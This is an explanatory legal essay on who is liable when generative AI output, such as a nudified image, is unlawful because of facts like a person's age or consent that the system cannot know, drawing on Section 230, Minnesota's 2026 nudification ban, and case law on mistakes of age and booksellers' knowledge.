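# Liability when an AI system cannot know the fact that makes its output illegal

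## The problem and the legal standards

An *external fact* is a fact that makes content illegal but that nobody can establish from the content or the request alone. For example, an intimate picture may be lawful if the person shown is an adult who agreed to it, and a serious crime if she is a child. An accusation may be fair reporting or libel, depending on whether it is true. The legality of what generative AI systems produce, such as text and images, often depends on external facts, and courts and legislatures are now working out who should be liable when the output turns out to be illegal.

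Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a clothed person, types "she is 22 and agrees", and asks for a nude version. The person in the photograph could be 17 or 25. The file may carry a date, but the user could have changed it. Even if she is 22 now, the photograph may have been taken six years ago, when she was 16. Consent is even harder to establish, because it depends on what passed between two people, which the photograph doesn't show. The typed sentence is some evidence, but it comes from the person who benefits if the system accepts it, and a dishonest user would send the same file and words as an honest one.

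### Three ways of not knowing

The age of the woman in a photograph and whether she consented are matters of fact, but the AI system has no access to them. Companies describe their position similarly. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, warned investors in its stock-market filing that it may lack insight into, or control over, what third parties do with its AI. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted that warning against the company in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

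Often, though, a company with "no access" to a fact could check it at some expense. It could ask for an identity document, run software that estimates age from a face, or write to the woman. A document proves somebody's age, but the company must still match it to the photograph and keep a stranger's passport details safe. Age estimation gives a range, so it helps least around the eighteenth birthday, when an accurate answer matters most legally. Writing to the woman would settle consent if her address came from someone other than the user. The cheapest step is to ask the user, but the user would only repeat what they had already typed. Many services don't do even this. The Minnesota lawyers cited a study in which fewer than half of "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nude images, asked whether the person had consented.

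Sometimes there may be no real age to discover. If the uploaded photograph was itself made by an image generator, the figure in it has no date of birth and cannot consent or refuse. The statement "She is 22" is then fiction rather than a false claim, and no amount of checking can establish her age. A law that depends on what the accused knew about her age cannot apply, so a legislature has to use another test, such as how old the figure looks, or leave the image unregulated.

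The effect of liability depends on whether a company can check the fact at a reasonable cost. If it can, the threat of liability can push it to pay for the check. If it can't, the threat can only lead it to refuse the request or accept damages as a cost of business. The system often cannot determine which case applies, because a photograph of a real woman and a generated one arrive as the same kind of file.

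### Developer, deployer and user

The *developer* trains or builds the AI model. The *deployer* offers it to the public in a product or on a platform. The *user* is the person whose request leads to the output. One company can be both developer and deployer, as xAI is with Grok's image generator. In other cases, different parties hold these roles. A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, and never see any of the requests people later make of the model.

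These parties know different things. The user chose the woman, may know her, and can usually ask her. The deployer sees the request and perhaps many thousands like it, so it may have a good idea how often such assurances are false without knowing whether this one is. A developer that is not also the deployer knows what the model can do but nothing about the request. Yet only the developer can train the model to refuse the whole class of requests. Much of the argument over liability arises because the party with the best knowledge of the fact has the least control over what the system can do.

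### The four standards

*Strict liability* is liability for an act or harm regardless of what the person knew or how careful they were. In the British case *Pharmaceutical Society v Storkwain* (1986), a pharmacist supplied drugs on a forged prescription. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that the pharmacist was blameless but upheld the conviction, so the pharmacist bore the risk of an external fact, the forgery. Canadian usage differs. Since 1978, "strict" liability there has allowed a defence of due diligence, and an offence without that defence is one of "absolute" liability.

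*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. *Recklessness* is consciously ignoring a substantial risk that the fact exists. Under the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a pattern for state criminal law, both require a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and a "gross deviation" from proper conduct. The negligent person is unaware of the risk but should have recognized it. A civil negligence claim requires only an ordinary lack of care, so a deployer could owe damages for a lapse that would never support a conviction.

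A *knowledge standard* limits liability to people who actually knew the fact or deliberately avoided learning it. *Scienter* is the American legal term for the guilty knowledge that an offence requires. Under the code, someone who is aware of a "high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. A user who strongly suspects that the woman is not 22 and for that reason avoids asking has knowledge, but one who carelessly believes that she is 22 does not. *Constructive knowledge*, a looser standard, is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who should have known the fact or had a signal of it, such as a complaint from the woman herself.

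These standards are hard to apply to a company that relies on software. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), investors sued Meta over fraudulent share advertisements on its platforms. Meta replied that its review of advertisements was automatic, so no person had taken even the brief look that would have exposed the fraud. The federal judge called this argument "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software and could not rely on that choice to plead ignorance. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) criticises the ruling for passing over the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. In the invented request, suppose the deployer's filter scores the photograph as 80 per cent likely to show a minor, and no employee ever reads the score. If the score counts as the company's awareness of a high probability, every improvement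 in the filter adds to the company's legal exposure. If it does not, the company is better off when no employee reads the scores.

When a criminal statute does not specify a state of mind, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness. It allows liability without fault only for "violations", minor offences that carry no prison term, and for offences outside the code whose legislators plainly meant to impose it. English courts reach a similar result by presuming that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind. A mistake of fact therefore defeats a charge whenever it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind, though age in sex offences has long had its own rules. Under the code, an accused who would have committed a lesser offence on the facts as they believed them is still guilty, but only at the grade of that lesser offence. In the invented request, a user who honestly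 believed the woman was 22 but knew that she had not agreed would be in that position wherever making such an image without consent is a crime.

The burden of proof matters as much as the legal standard. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove each element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt; a civil claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. An *affirmative defence* shifts part of the burden to the accused, who must raise it and usually prove it. One example is in a 1998 U.S. law, since blocked by the courts, against commercial websites that made sexual material available to minors. It comes directly after Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) in the U.S. Code. A site had a defence if it had in good faith demanded a credit card or an adult access code, accepted a digital certificate of age, or taken any other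 reasonable measures "feasible under available technology". The defence depended on the site's precautions, which it could show from its own records, rather than on the visitor's age, which nobody could determine. If the person in a picture can never be traced, the burden of proof may decide the case.

Criminal punishment and civil damages also have different purposes. A conviction carries stigma and possibly prison, which is the main reason lawyers resist strict liability in criminal law. Damages compensate the person harmed, and making a blameless company pay for a loss is less odd than calling it a criminal.

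Now suppose the system makes the picture and the woman, an adult, never consented. The table applies each standard to a simple rule against making an intimate image of a real person without consent.

| Standard | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Liable, if the rule reaches those who build the model; safeguards are no defence | Liable; the user's assurance is no defence | Liable, even after an honest mistake |
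| Negligence | Liable if a careful developer would have trained the model to refuse | Liable if a careful operator would not have relied on a typed sentence | Liable if a reasonable person would have asked her |
| Recklessness | Liable if its staff saw a substantial risk of such images and released the model regardless | Liable if its staff saw that many assurances were false and kept the feature running | Liable if the user realised that she might well not have agreed |
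| Knowledge | Normally not liable, having never seen the request | Not liable, unless its staff knew about this woman or arranged not to find out | Liable if the user invented her agreement |

Under a knowledge standard, usually only the user can be held liable, so a victim who cannot identify the user may have no one to hold responsible. According to testimony that the Minnesota lawyers cited, more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

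Minnesota's legislators took the opposite approach in May 2026 and removed most of the external facts from the rule. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users turn a picture of an identifiable person into a realistic nude. The ban applies regardless of the person's age or consent, or what the owner knew. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The law exempts tools that depend on the user's own technical skill. One external fact still matters, because the law covers only identifiable people and not invented faces.

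xAI sued to block the law. As Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, it argues that the law makes providers answer for images that users create in spite of safeguards, and that it reaches some consensual images as well. A federal judge refused on 4 September 2026 to suspend the law during the suit. The judge did not decide whether it is constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day. By then xAI had disabled nudification for users in the state, so a Minnesotan who sends Grok the invented request should meet a refusal whether the sentence is true or false. That is a real loss to a 22-year-old who did agree, though to most people probably a small one. With other kinds of content the same reaction costs more, and lawyers call it the *chilling effect*: the loss of lawful speech when people stay silent for fear of liability.

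### Section 230 and generated output

In the United States, the first question is whether the company can be held liable for the output at all. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. Courts have applied this rule even where the platform had received complaints, so for hosted content it hardly matters what the platform knew about the external fact. The immunity does not apply to federal criminal law, including the statutes on the sexual exploitation of children, but it overrides inconsistent state law, on which most claims by injured people rest.

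A company loses Section 230 immunity if it helps create the information, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Many courts test for *material contribution*, meaning whether the company contributed to what makes the content unlawful. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) shows how fine the line can be. In a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com, an appeals court protected an open text box in which people described the flatmate they wanted, but not search and email systems that filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. Google kept its immunity over a search result that misleadingly linked a man to an indecency case, because it had only trimmed and reformatted other people's text. A company that paid researchers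 to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold the records lost its immunity.

The argument for extending Section 230 immunity to generated output is that a chatbot responds only when prompted and predicts likely words from text that other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines' automatic suggestions, which work in a loosely similar way, and the same neutral process produces both lawful and unlawful answers. The argument against is stronger on the statutory wording, because the words or pixels are new, and if a model makes up an accusation, no third party made it. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes Chris Cox, a co-author of Section 230, as saying that it "will not be a defense" for illegal content that ChatGPT creates. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that immunity would leave a person libelled by a chatbot with no one to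 sue. Jess Miers, another law professor, agrees that providers are at least part-creators but finds it hard to justify liability where a user has deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards.

*Bouck* is the closest thing to a test so far. The investors alleged that Meta's advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images from the fraudsters' instructions. The judge held that, if so, Section 230 did not protect Meta. Under the ruling, quoted in Tushnet's blog post *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a service may "structure the information provided by users" but may not create that information. On the same day, the same judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. *Bouck* is weak authority, however, because the judge assumed the allegations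 were true, made no findings of fact, and in June 2026 dismissed the suit on a securities law ground.

The two rulings support different answers on the hypothetical request. The system added the nude body to the user's photograph, which makes the case resemble *Bouck*. But the picture is unlawful only because the woman did not consent, and the company did nothing to cause that. The judge in *Suddeth* located the "core illegality" in the fraudsters' choice to use the plaintiffs' likeness without permission, and a deployer could argue the same about its user. The stronger argument seems to be that Meta had made no content in *Suddeth*, whereas here the company's system made the image complained of. If so, a company can materially contribute to an illegality it had no way of detecting.

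A company that loses the immunity is not automatically liable, since the claimant must still prove the underlying wrong. But treating the company as the content's creator rather than its host can also change the state of mind that the claimant has to prove. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, write that to hold a platform liable for helping a false advertiser, a plaintiff must show that the platform knew of the falsehood, and that routine review of the content probably would not prove this. To hold the platform directly liable as the creator, the plaintiff would need to show only that its tool had generated the advertisement. In cases about external facts, then, whether the company created the content can determine whether the claimant has to prove what it knew.

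In the Minnesota suit, the state argued that Grok's image generator merely helps users make their own content, quoting xAI's phrase "images and videos that users create", to show that xAI is not speaking and so has no free-speech right to assert. A company seeking Section 230 immunity would say much the same about itself. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in the second part of *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), describes the underlying theory as a tradeoff in which a platform's immunity weakens and its free-speech claim strengthens the more the content is its own. The firm warns that a company may end up with neither protection.

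Defendants have been slow to seek a ruling on whether Section 230 protects AI output. When a radio host sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, the company did not invoke Section 230 and won on ordinary libel grounds, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. The lawsuits over Grok's images may produce a ruling, but in one proposed class action in California, xAI asked the court in 2026 to halt the case while it sought a transfer to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich has already treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own content and barred the company from repeating false claims about two publishers, Techdirt reported in July 2026.

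The American question became more important in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid the lawsuit. A company that loses the Section 230 argument early in a case can no longer appeal immediately. It must first go through the exchange of evidence, where a claimant finds out what its staff knew. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that the statute had been valuable mainly because it got bad cases thrown out at the start.

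## Sex offences: when a mistake about age is an excuse

Since the nineteenth century, criminal courts have debated whether to punish someone who made a good-faith mistake about a young person's age. These cases are an imperfect guide to the liability of a company running software, because the accused had met the other person. But they contain unusually careful reasoning about who should bear the risk of an unknown fact.

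### Wrong anyway

Henry Prince took Annie Phillips, an unmarried girl of about 14, from her father's possession against her father's will. An English Act of 1861 made it an offence to "unlawfully take" a girl under 16 out of her father's possession, and the section did not mention knowledge of her age. The jury found that she had told Prince she was 18, that he believed her, and that his belief was reasonable. In *Regina v. Prince* (1875), the Court for Crown Cases Reserved still upheld the conviction, by fifteen judges to one.

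Baron Bramwell, writing for six of the fifteen, accepted that crime normally requires a guilty mind but thought Prince had one. In his view, taking a girl from her father without lawful cause was "wrong in itself", whatever her exact age, and a man who chose to do it bore the risk that she would turn out to be under 16. Under this "wrong anyway" argument, a mistake does not excuse the accused if he would still have been doing wrong had the facts been as he believed.

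Bramwell put the risk of a mistake about age on the accused, but he would have excused some other mistakes. He said that a man who wrongly believed that the father had agreed would have no guilty mind, and neither would one who did not know that the girl was in anybody's care. Each would have thought he was doing nothing wrong.

Justice Blackburn spoke for a larger group and relied more on the text. Neighbouring sections of the Act punished sex with a girl under 10 as one offence and with a girl of 10 or 11 as a lesser one. If the offences required knowledge of age, a man who reasonably believed that a girl of 9 was 10 would escape both charges, because he did not know that she was under 10 and she was not 10 or 11. Blackburn called this result "monstrous" and concluded that Parliament meant such a man to act "at his peril".

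Justice Brett, the one dissenter, reviewed the older law and found that a man who took a willing girl of 18 from her father committed no crime and gave the father no grounds to sue. Brett would therefore have excused any reasonable mistake if the accused would have been committing no offence on the facts as he believed them. That rule also closes Blackburn's gap, because a man who thinks the girl is ten knows he is committing the lesser crime and so runs the risk of the greater one. Brett would also have convicted a man who took a girl "without caring to consider" how old she was.

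Bramwell and Brett disagreed about whether an act that is immoral but lawful is enough to put the risk of a mistake about age on the defendant. Brett seems to have had the better argument. A rule that depends on what judges consider wrong is hard to know in advance and becomes outdated as moral views change. Few people today would say that an 18-year-old who leaves home willingly has been stolen from her father.

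### Courts that accepted the mistake

American courts followed *Prince* for decades. California's did so in 1896, when the age of consent there was 14. The Supreme Court of California stopped following it in *People v. Hernandez* (1964). The defendant's companion of several months was three months short of 18, by then the age of consent, and the trial judge had refused to hear evidence that he reasonably believed she was old enough.

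The Californian judges rejected the older view that a man in this position consciously takes a chance. They reasoned that someone who has satisfied himself of the girl's age on reasonable evidence has taken no chance, and that his intention does not become more wicked when he later learns that she misled him. But they accepted that nobody could reasonably claim such a belief about an obviously young child, and that the legislature could still impose strict liability if it said so. Twenty years later, in *People v. Olsen* (1984), the Supreme Court of California refused to extend the defence to a separate offence protecting children under 14, although the girl was only two months short of 14.

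Most other states did not follow. When Maryland's highest court rejected the defence in *Garnett v. State* (1993), it counted seventeen states whose statutes allowed it in some form and four more whose top courts had read it into the law. The other twenty-nine refused it. The count is old, and several of the twenty-one allowed the defence only for older teenagers or lesser offences, but a majority of states probably still refuse it. The refusals can be harsh. Garnett, who was 20 and had an IQ of 52, said that the 13-year-old girl and her friends had told him she was 16. Under such a rule, even checking an identity document gives no legal protection. In Wisconsin, *State v. Jadowski* (2004) denied the defence to a man who offered to show that a girl of 15 carried what looked like a state identity card giving her age as 19.

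In *CC v Ireland, Attorney General and DPP* (2006), the applicant had sex at 18 with a girl under 15 who, he said, had told him she was 16. The offence dated from 1935, carried up to life imprisonment and allowed no defence of mistake. The Supreme Court of Ireland had ruled in 2005 that the legislature had removed the defence on purpose. In May 2006 it held that the legislature had no power under the constitution to do so, because a morally innocent person could be sent to prison for life. Ireland's age of consent was 17, however, so on his own account the applicant was still committing a lesser offence. Brett would have made him bear the risk that the offence was more serious than he believed. Under the *Model Penal Code* he would have been convicted at the lower grade.

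Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office pointed out in its *Advice on the Criminal Law (Sexual Offences) Bill 2006* (2006) that the ruling left a gap in the law. One man already in prison for the offence won his release, and the Supreme Court sent him back within days. Parliament passed a replacement law ten days after the judgment. Under the *Criminal Law (Sexual Offences) Act 2006*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, a man charged over a child under 15 had a defence if he proved that he "honestly believed" the child had reached that age. The court had to consider whether he had reasonable grounds, but only as evidence that the belief was real. Amendments in 2017 tightened the test. According to the Law Reform Commission's revised text, the Act now requires that he was "reasonably mistaken", judged by what a reasonable person would have concluded.

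The 2017 version required the accused to prove that he was more likely than not mistaken about the child's age. A man convicted of an offence he committed at 19 against a child of 15 challenged that requirement and won in the High Court. The Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal in 2023, so the requirement no longer applied in cases about children under 17. According to The Irish Times' *Law on proof of reasonable mistake about age* (2023), the judges accepted that the accused should carry some burden and that his mistake must be reasonable, but they thought the standard created an "unnecessarily high risk" of convicting people who really were mistaken. The accused now only has to raise a reasonable doubt. The court said that a challenge to the rule for younger children would raise very different considerations, but in 2024 the legislature repealed the stricter standard for them as well.

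### England's line at thirteen

English judges abandoned *Prince* in two steps. In the House of Lords' *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000), a boy of 15 was charged with inciting a girl of 13 to an indecent act, under a statute that protected children under 14 and did not mention the accused's state of mind. The Lords held that the prosecution had to prove he did not honestly believe she was 14 or over. The belief did not have to be reasonable. Lord Nicholls reasoned that convicting someone for an unreasonable belief punishes negligence, and Parliament had not said that it wanted to do so. In *R v K* (2001), the Lords applied the same rule to a man of 26 and a girl of 14 who had told him she was 16. The Crown argued that Parliament had written belief defences into other parts of the section and had deliberately left this one out. Lord Bingham answered that the Act was a patchwork of older statutes,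 so such comparisons proved little. His answer also weakens Blackburn's argument in *Prince*, which depended on reading neighbouring sections together.

Parliament then set its own rule in the Sexual Offences Act 2003. If the child is between 13 and 15, the prosecution must prove that the accused did not reasonably believe the child was 16 or over, so an honest but careless belief is no longer an excuse. If the child is under 13, no belief about age is an excuse.

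One reason for the line is that an adult can easily take a girl of 15 for 16, but a sincere belief that a child of 12 is 16 is much rarer, so a strict rule at that age convicts few people who took care. In 2023 the Irish judges similarly said that the age of a child under 15 is generally easier to judge than that of someone in the mid-teens, and added that younger children are more vulnerable. A strict rule also spares the child a trial about how old she looked, although the Irish court was not persuaded that putting a heavier burden of proof on the accused did much to reduce distress in the witness box.

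The other reason is the "wrong anyway" argument, in a form that even Brett could accept. A person who wrongly thinks a 12-year-old is 13, 14 or 15 still believes facts that would make the act a crime. He would be innocent on the facts as he believed them only if he thought she was at least 16.

The hardest case for the rule was *Regina v G* (2008), which the House of Lords decided on agreed facts. G was 15. The girl was 12, had told him she was 15 and had in fact agreed to sex. He pleaded guilty to rape of a child under 13, which carries a maximum sentence of life. The trial judge ordered a year's detention, which the Court of Appeal replaced with a conditional discharge. G argued that convicting him regardless of his belief about her age breached the presumption of innocence. He also argued that prosecuting him for this offence, when a lesser one existed for offenders under 18, breached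 his right to respect for private life.

He lost on both points. All five judges held that the right to a fair trial governs how a state proves an offence, not what the offence contains. They divided three to two on private life. Lord Hoffmann reasoned, much as Bramwell had, that someone who has sex with a person who is on any view a child takes a chance on her exact age. Baroness Hale stressed that G could choose whether to do the act at all. The European Court of Human Rights declared his complaint inadmissible in *G. v the United Kingdom* (2011). The dissenters seem to have been right that the label "rape" fitted him badly, and a light sentence does not remove it. But that objection concerns the name of the crime, because G was guilty of the lesser offence on his own account.

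A mistake about age is no excuse if the child is under 10 in the *Model Penal Code*, under 13 in England, or under 14 in California's separate offence. Ireland has no such cutoff.

### Do the reasons carry over?

The "wrong anyway" argument works only if the conduct is wrong without the external fact. Making an intimate image of an adult who has agreed to it is lawful, and calling it immoral would repeat the reasoning Brett objected to. It was an offence to possess naval stores that bore the Admiralty's mark, but in *R v Sleep* (1861) the court refused to convict a man when the jury could not say that he knew of the mark. Bramwell himself approved of that decision because having unmarked stores is not wrong. A deployer whose system makes a picture that would have been lawful if the woman had been 22 seems much closer to Sleep's case than to Prince's.

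The argument has more force against a user who knows that the woman has not agreed and is mistaken only about her age, because he would be doing wrong even if the facts were as he believes. The same may be true of a deployer whose product exists mainly to undress strangers in images. But the argument does not apply to a mistake about consent, which Bramwell would have excused.

Hale's point about choice also applies less the further a party is from the user. Prince, Hernandez and K had each met the girl in his case and could look again, ask someone else or walk away with little to lose. A user who knows the woman in the photograph is in roughly that position. The deployer has met nobody and can walk away only by refusing every such request.

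The tests based on belief are also hard to apply to a company. The defence in *Hernandez* is for an accused who has formed a view of the girl's age on reasonable evidence, but when software handles the request, nobody at the deployer forms any view of this woman's age. The company would be guilty on a literal reading of *B v DPP*, because the mental element there is the absence of an honest belief that the child was old enough. Lord Nicholls is very unlikely to have intended that. But Brett's remark about the man who does not care to consider the girl's age seems to fit a deployer that accepts every assurance of age while knowing that many are false. The English rule for children of 13 to 15 is easier to apply, because a court can ask what checks a reasonable operator would have made.

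The idea of tiers probably carries over best to AI systems. Lawmakers imposed strict liability where age is easiest to see and so depends least on outside information. Age-estimation software is also less reliable near the age limit, so a law could impose strict liability for pictures of people who are plainly children and require reasonable care with the rest.

Judges have also distinguished punishment from compensation. In 1997 the Irish Supreme Court rejected a bill that would have made employers criminally liable for discrimination by their staff, whether or not they knew of it, because an employer "devoid of any guilty intent" could face two years in prison. In *Hearne v Garton* (1859), the senders had sent oil of vitriol by rail without marking it, which was an offence under a railway statute. They had made proper inquiries, but someone had deceived them about what was in the parcels.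 The judges refused to convict, though two of them thought the senders would be liable in a civil claim because they had taken another man's word for the contents. In *Prince*, Bramwell and Brett disagreed on most points, but both treated the acquittal as correct.

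## Sellers of books and films: the knowledge rule

A bookseller knows less about his goods than Prince or Hernandez could have known about the girl he had met. He sells finished works made by others, perhaps thousands of them, and rarely meets anyone who appears in them. American courts have given such sellers more protection than defendants who had met the young person, relying on both freedom of speech and fairness to the accused.

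### The bookseller who had not read the book

Eleazer Smith kept a bookshop in Los Angeles and sold a pulp novel called *Sweeter Than Life*, which he had never read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*. In 1956 a court sentenced him to 30 days in jail under a city ordinance that made it unlawful to have an obscene book anywhere books were sold. The state courts held that the prosecution did not have to prove that Smith knew what was in the book. They counted this in the ordinance's favour, because California already had an obscenity law that required knowledge and the ordinance added to it.

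The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959). Obscene books have no constitutional protection, the Court assumed that this one was obscene, and the ordinance did not punish the sale of lawful books. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, therefore had to explain how a penalty on unprotected books could limit the sale of protected ones.

Brennan reasoned that if a shopkeeper can go to jail for a book he has never opened, and the law has its intended effect, he will stock only books he has inspected. Because one person can read only a small part of what a shop can hold, the shop will carry fewer books, and lawful ones will disappear along with the obscene ones. The state cannot ban those lawful books directly, and Brennan held that it could not get the same result by frightening the person who sells them. He called the seller's self-censorship "hardly less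 virulent for being privately administered". This is the source of the chilling-effect argument against strict liability for content. The argument chiefly protects readers, who would otherwise lose books that no court had found unlawful.

The city had compared its ordinance to food law, which punishes a distributor of bad food however careful he was. Brennan accepted that a state may make food distributors the "strictest censors of their merchandise". No constitutional right protects the sale of a particular brand of tinned meat, so the public loses little of constitutional value when a grocer is overcautious. On this reasoning, strict liability for booksellers is objectionable because overcautious sellers would keep protected books from the public, even if books are no harder to inspect than food.

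Brennan also relied on *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), in which the Court stopped California from making taxpayers prove they deserved an exemption, because that burden would discourage them from speaking freely. A law that drops strict liability but makes the seller prove his innocence may therefore still chill lawful speech.

The argument is a prediction, and the Court had no evidence of what Los Angeles booksellers had actually done. Justice Harlan, who would have ordered a new trial on another ground, complained of the "meagre" material and thought the supposed difference between this ordinance and one requiring knowledge "more dialectical than real". Justice Black, who would have allowed no censorship at all, had a similar doubt. He wrote that the threat of prison frightens booksellers either way, and that if knowledge is as easy to prove as Brennan suggested, a city need only add a few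 words to its ordinance. Brennan himself conceded that any criminal obscenity law causes some self-censorship. Still, the difference seems real, because a seller under a knowledge rule can stay out of jail by not selling what he knows to be obscene, while under strict liability he is safe only if he has read everything in the shop and judged it correctly.

The ruling was also narrower than its reasoning. *Smith* excluded criminal liability with no mental element at all, but Brennan declined to say what state of mind the Constitution requires, or whether a state might sometimes require a bookseller to investigate further or explain why he had not. This left room for liability based on recklessness and perhaps some form of negligence. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974) the Court settled one of the open points, holding that the prosecution must show that the seller knew the contents and character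 of the material, but not that he knew the law would class it as obscene.

### A performer's age on a videotape

Smith could have read the novel and formed a view of it. An actor's age may not be clear from the film, so a seller who watches every tape in his shop may still not know whether he is breaking the law.

In 1986 and 1987 undercover police in Los Angeles, posing as pornography retailers, investigated Rubin Gottesman, who ran a company called X-Citement Video. During the investigation the press reported that a well-known performer had made films before she turned 18. An officer then asked Gottesman for tapes of those films. Gottesman sold him 49 and two months later shipped eight more to Hawaii. The trial judge found that Gottesman knew she had been under age, sentenced him to 12 months in prison and fined him $100,000.

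Gottesman challenged the statute itself. The Protection of Children Against Sexual Exploitation Act of 1977 punished anyone who "knowingly" transported, shipped, received or distributed a visual depiction "if" its making involved a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The Ninth Circuit had already decided that "knowingly" applied only to the transporting and receiving. Under that reading, a seller could go to prison without knowing that anyone in the film was a minor.

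In *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit considered itself bound by that reading and struck down the distribution section. Two of the three judges applied *Smith* directly. They thought that sellers would handle fewer lawful films if they had to learn the ages of actors they had no direct contact with. They held that the First Amendment requires proof that the seller knew at least one performer was under 18.

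Gottesman had also argued that, because a 17-year-old performer is hard to tell from an adult, the chilling effect would lead sellers to refuse films with anyone who looked close to 18, including actors of 23 or 25. He was challenging Congress's decision to set the limit at 18 instead of 16. The judges saw some force in the argument but would not strike down the age limit because of it. His example suggests that a strict rule about age removes lawful material unevenly, with young-looking adults losing the most.

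Judge Kozinski, dissenting in part, agreed that Gottesman's conviction could not stand under a strict liability theory. He was troubled that a seller with an innocent mind might go to prison over a short scene in one of thousands of tapes. But he thought recklessness was enough to convict. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court had upheld a ban on possessing child pornography that required only recklessness about age. Kozinski reasoned that if a person can go to prison for recklessly keeping such an image at home, a dealer can go to prison for recklessly selling one. He would have read recklessness into the federal statute and sent the case back for a new trial.

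The Supreme Court saved the statute in a different way. In *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc* (1994), it held by seven votes to two that "knowingly" applied to both the sexual nature of the material and the age of the performers. Chief Justice Rehnquist admitted that this was not the most natural grammatical reading, but he thought the natural one led to absurd results. Under that reading, a druggist who returns developed film without looking at it "knowingly distributes" whatever is on it, a courier who carries a box marked "film" knowingly transports it, and a new tenant who stores the last tenant's unopened post might be guilty of knowingly receiving its contents.

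Rehnquist's other reason came from ordinary criminal law, in which courts presume that a guilty mind is required for each element that turns innocent conduct into a crime. Sexual films of adults are lawful unless they are obscene, so he called the performers' age "the crucial element separating legal innocence from wrongful conduct". Brett had reasoned similarly in *Prince*. Drew Days, the government's lawyer, explained at the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument that the section had at first covered only obscene material, and the performer's youth merely increased the penalty. A seller who was mistaken about her age was then committing an offence anyway. In 1984 Congress removed the obscenity requirement, and age alone then separated a lawful sale from a crime with a maximum of ten years in prison.

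Rehnquist also addressed the old rule that a man accused of a sex offence was not excused by a reasonable mistake about the girl's age. The U.S. Supreme Court answered in a footnote that such a man meets the young person and can fairly be required to find out her age, whereas a distributor has only an image, which he cannot question. It gave the same reason for allowing film producers, who also meet the performers, to be convicted without proof that they knew a performer was underage.

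### Scalia's dissent

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, thought the Court had rewritten the statute. He compared the statute to a simpler sentence with the same structure, which fines anyone who "knowingly double-parks" if it happens during rush hour. Nobody would read that as requiring the driver to know it was rush hour. He argued that the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind applies when a statute is silent or ambiguous on the point, and that this statute was neither.

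Scalia's reading of the grammar is better. The examples of the druggist, the courier and the tenant also support Rehnquist's reading less than he claimed, because none of these people knew that the material was sexual. All three would be acquitted under a middle rule that required a seller to know he was dealing in sexually explicit material but not to know the performers' ages. Justice Breyer had distinguished these possibilities at oral argument, and the Justice Department had described something like the middle rule to Congress when it commented on the original bill. Rehnquist rejected it mainly because he thought "knowingly" could not sensibly apply to one part of the clause and skip the other. Scalia found it odd that the majority insisted on syntax here after setting it aside earlier.

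He then defended the middle rule. He argued that pornography has less constitutional protection than political or literary speech, so losing some of it to sellers' caution does less harm. He also noted that the producers are often abroad or impossible to find, and that a dealer's knowledge of age is hard to prove. In his view, people who choose to trade in hard-core material can fairly be made to ensure that they are not paying for the abuse of children, just as men who have sex with willing partners bear the risk that the partner is under age. But Congress had written a stricter rule, which caught even people who had no idea that the film was sexual. Scalia agreed that this rule was unconstitutional, so he would have let Gottesman go free.

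Scalia and the majority mainly disagreed about how much the lost material mattered. Both could accept that a strict rule would lead dealers to drop films with young-looking adults. Scalia considered that loss tolerable because the rule would make it harder to profit from abused children. The majority thought it raised serious constitutional doubts, although the Court never decided that the middle rule would be invalid. Neither side defended the middle rule's constitutionality at oral argument, and Days said only that the question was not before the Court.

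Scalia's comparison with sex offences is weaker because the dealer cannot question the performer. He can ask the producer for proof of her age, but a producer who has used a child has a strong reason to supply false papers.

### What counts as knowing

Prosecutors can prove a seller's knowledge without a confession. In *Smith*, the city argued that booksellers would deny having read their stock. Brennan replied that a court could infer knowledge from the circumstances, even if nobody had seen the seller open the book. Justice Frankfurter added that a bookseller may know what kind of book he is selling from its reputation or appeal. A performer's age is harder to infer from the goods, so evidence of what people told the seller matters more. In Gottesman's case, the press had reported the performer's age, and his customer had asked for the films because of it.

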